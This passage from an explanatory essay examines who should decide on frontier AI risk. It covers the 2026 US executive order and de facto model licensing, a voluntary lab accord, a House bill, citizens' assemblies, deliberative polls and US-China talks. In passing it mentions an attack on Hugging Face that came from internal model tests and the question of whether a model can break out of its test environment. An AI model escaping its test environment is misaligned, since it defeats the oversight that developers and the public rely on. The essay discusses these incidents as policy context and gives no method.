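Under an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, a lab may give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). Just Security argued that the president could not have imposed licensing anyway without authority from an existing or new law.

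Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because officials had used no formal tests or agreed thresholds. It was also hard to tell whether the officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Later in June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

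The government can therefore restrict a release without a licensing law. But restricting the release of GPT-5.6 did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face about two weeks later, which came from internal tests.

A reasonable argument for letting officials decide for the public is that voters elect the president and officials can examine evidence that would be dangerous to publish. But in Britain, HSE publishes the levels of risk it considers tolerable, so voters can object to them without seeing a particular factory's security plans. Americans can't examine the Trump administration's framework for AI in this way, because officials finalised it in August and had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

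The government's testers are also short of money and independence. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A White House office recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story published by América TeVé. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports.

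Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and will "aim" to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An outside auditor is useful, but a company's board answers to its owners, and the public can't use the accord to refuse anything.

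A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November would make government review compulsory. A lab would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful model for 30 days before release, or 60 if the agency needed longer, and would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the lab could release the model. The bill would bind labs much more firmly than the accord, but it would not bind them during internal testing.

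The James Madison Institute warns that any such choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The order against Anthropic makes that objection a serious one. Published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts would make abuse harder and let the public see what officials were deciding on its behalf.

### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

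In a citizens' assembly, a few dozen or a few hundred people study a question together and then make recommendations. The organisers usually choose them by lot so that they resemble the population. A deliberative poll is similar, but it measures what participants think instead of asking them to agree.

The organisers of a deliberative poll first ask a random sample of people for their opinions. The participants then read a briefing that people with different views have checked for balance, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. Afterwards they answer the same questions again, as does a control group that did not deliberate. Suppose support for a pause rises from 40% to 55% among the participants and from 40% to 45% in the control group. The deliberation accounts for about 10 of the 15 points, and something else, such as the news, accounts for the other five.

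In October 2025 Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a poll with 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. According to the lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, participants considered a Colorado consumer law on algorithms that make decisions about people, for example in housing and health care. The law doesn't cover chatbots or other generative AI. The samples were also small, so the margin of error is about 7 percentage points for the group of 202 and 14 for the group of 52.

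A month later, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents. *People Shaping AI* reports that participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks. They were open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part in the project, but the results were only advice to them.

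In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked statements about how to make AI safe, and OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that the organisers removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all. The ranking therefore let participants tell OpenAI what to be careful about, but not that it should stop developing AI.

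None of these exercises covered what chance of catastrophe people would accept, or whether labs should train stronger models. An assembly would be well suited to both questions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should bear and for what purpose, and at judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They are badly suited to diagnosing technical faults, which takes speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes access to dangerous information. They are also too slow to manage an emergency, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in one.

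For example, an assembly could have decided, months before the alarm at OpenAI on 27 June, that a lab must suspend its hacking tests after such an alarm until somebody outside the company agrees to restart them, even though no assembly could have traced the alarm's cause. An assembly could also consider the trade-offs in the Australian survey, such as a ten-year delay in return for a lower risk, and spend a weekend discussing what people would lose by waiting.

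The briefing would have to be prepared carefully, because learning about AI can move opinion in either direction. Stanford's Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law describes a deliberative poll in which people became more supportive of using AI in decisions about parole, welfare and refugees after learning more about it. In another, with 1,545 people in four countries, participants thought better of AI after discussing chatbots. At the Harvard event with Nate Soares, newcomers became more worried. A fair briefing on frontier risk would have to include both Bostrom's case for an early launch and Soares's case against one, and both Anthropic's risk report and METR's criticisms of it.

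An assembly's refusal would bind a lab only if a government or legislature acted on it. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly of 99 people and a chair recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion. The government then held a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the ban. A country could decide on an AI pause in the same way, but its vote would not bind labs in other countries.

### Agreements between countries

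A random sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include about 40 Americans and 170 Chinese people. The other 790 or so would be just as exposed to a catastrophe, and they depend on an agreement between governments about what labs may train, which countries have only begun to discuss.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and South Africa, the home country of Steven Boykey Sidley, the columnist who wanted a public vote, so his government would take part in the talks. The compact is still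 a proposal and is not binding on any country.

The United States and China have also started to discuss AI. After a summit in September, the American government announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

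US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included this. Nobody can enforce such a promise until the two governments say what would break it and let someone check for violations, and even then the leaders of two countries would be deciding for everyone else.

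### Should the public be able to say no?

A public refusal could lead to deaths. A country that votes against nuclear power may go on burning coal, which kills more people. Voters could also turn down AI that would have cured diseases, partly because people can't be sure whether they are among the patients it would have saved. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, but a weaker one against a pause that expires unless the public renews it, because a legislature can lift a pause but nobody can reverse an extinction. Deaths during a pause are also irreversible, so voters should hear an estimate of their number before deciding.

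Specialists can probably judge many technical questions better than voters, such as whether a model can break out of its test environment. But two specialists who both put the risk of catastrophe at 1% can still disagree about whether to accept it, and their training doesn't settle that disagreement. Many of the people who know the models best also work for the labs. For the plants at Canvey Island, specialists estimated the risk and ministers judged whether it was tolerable. Governments could divide the work this way for AI, with an assembly advising on the limit.

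The hardest objection is that if one country refuses, the work may move to another. Stratfor warned that restricting American models could let Chinese rivals win. Trump's framework doesn't cover open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the framework as relying on developers to cooperate, not on labs in hostile countries.

Whether a refusal reduces the danger depends on what the rival would have done otherwise. Suppose an American model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If Americans refuse it, there is a 90% chance that a less careful foreign lab builds one with a 2% risk instead. The refusal then raises the world's risk from 1% to

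90% × 2% = 1.8%.

If building the American model would keep a foreign lab from building its own, an American refusal would lower the risk only if the chance of a foreign replacement were below 50%. But if the foreign lab will build its model either way, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is about 3% with both models and 2% with only the foreign one, so an American refusal would lower the risk even though it wouldn't stop the rival.

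Sanders accepts that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately take cooperation with China, and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it American policy to seek a worldwide ban. A domestic law could make an AI treaty easier to reach, because a government without the legal power to stop its own labs can't credibly promise another country that they will stop.
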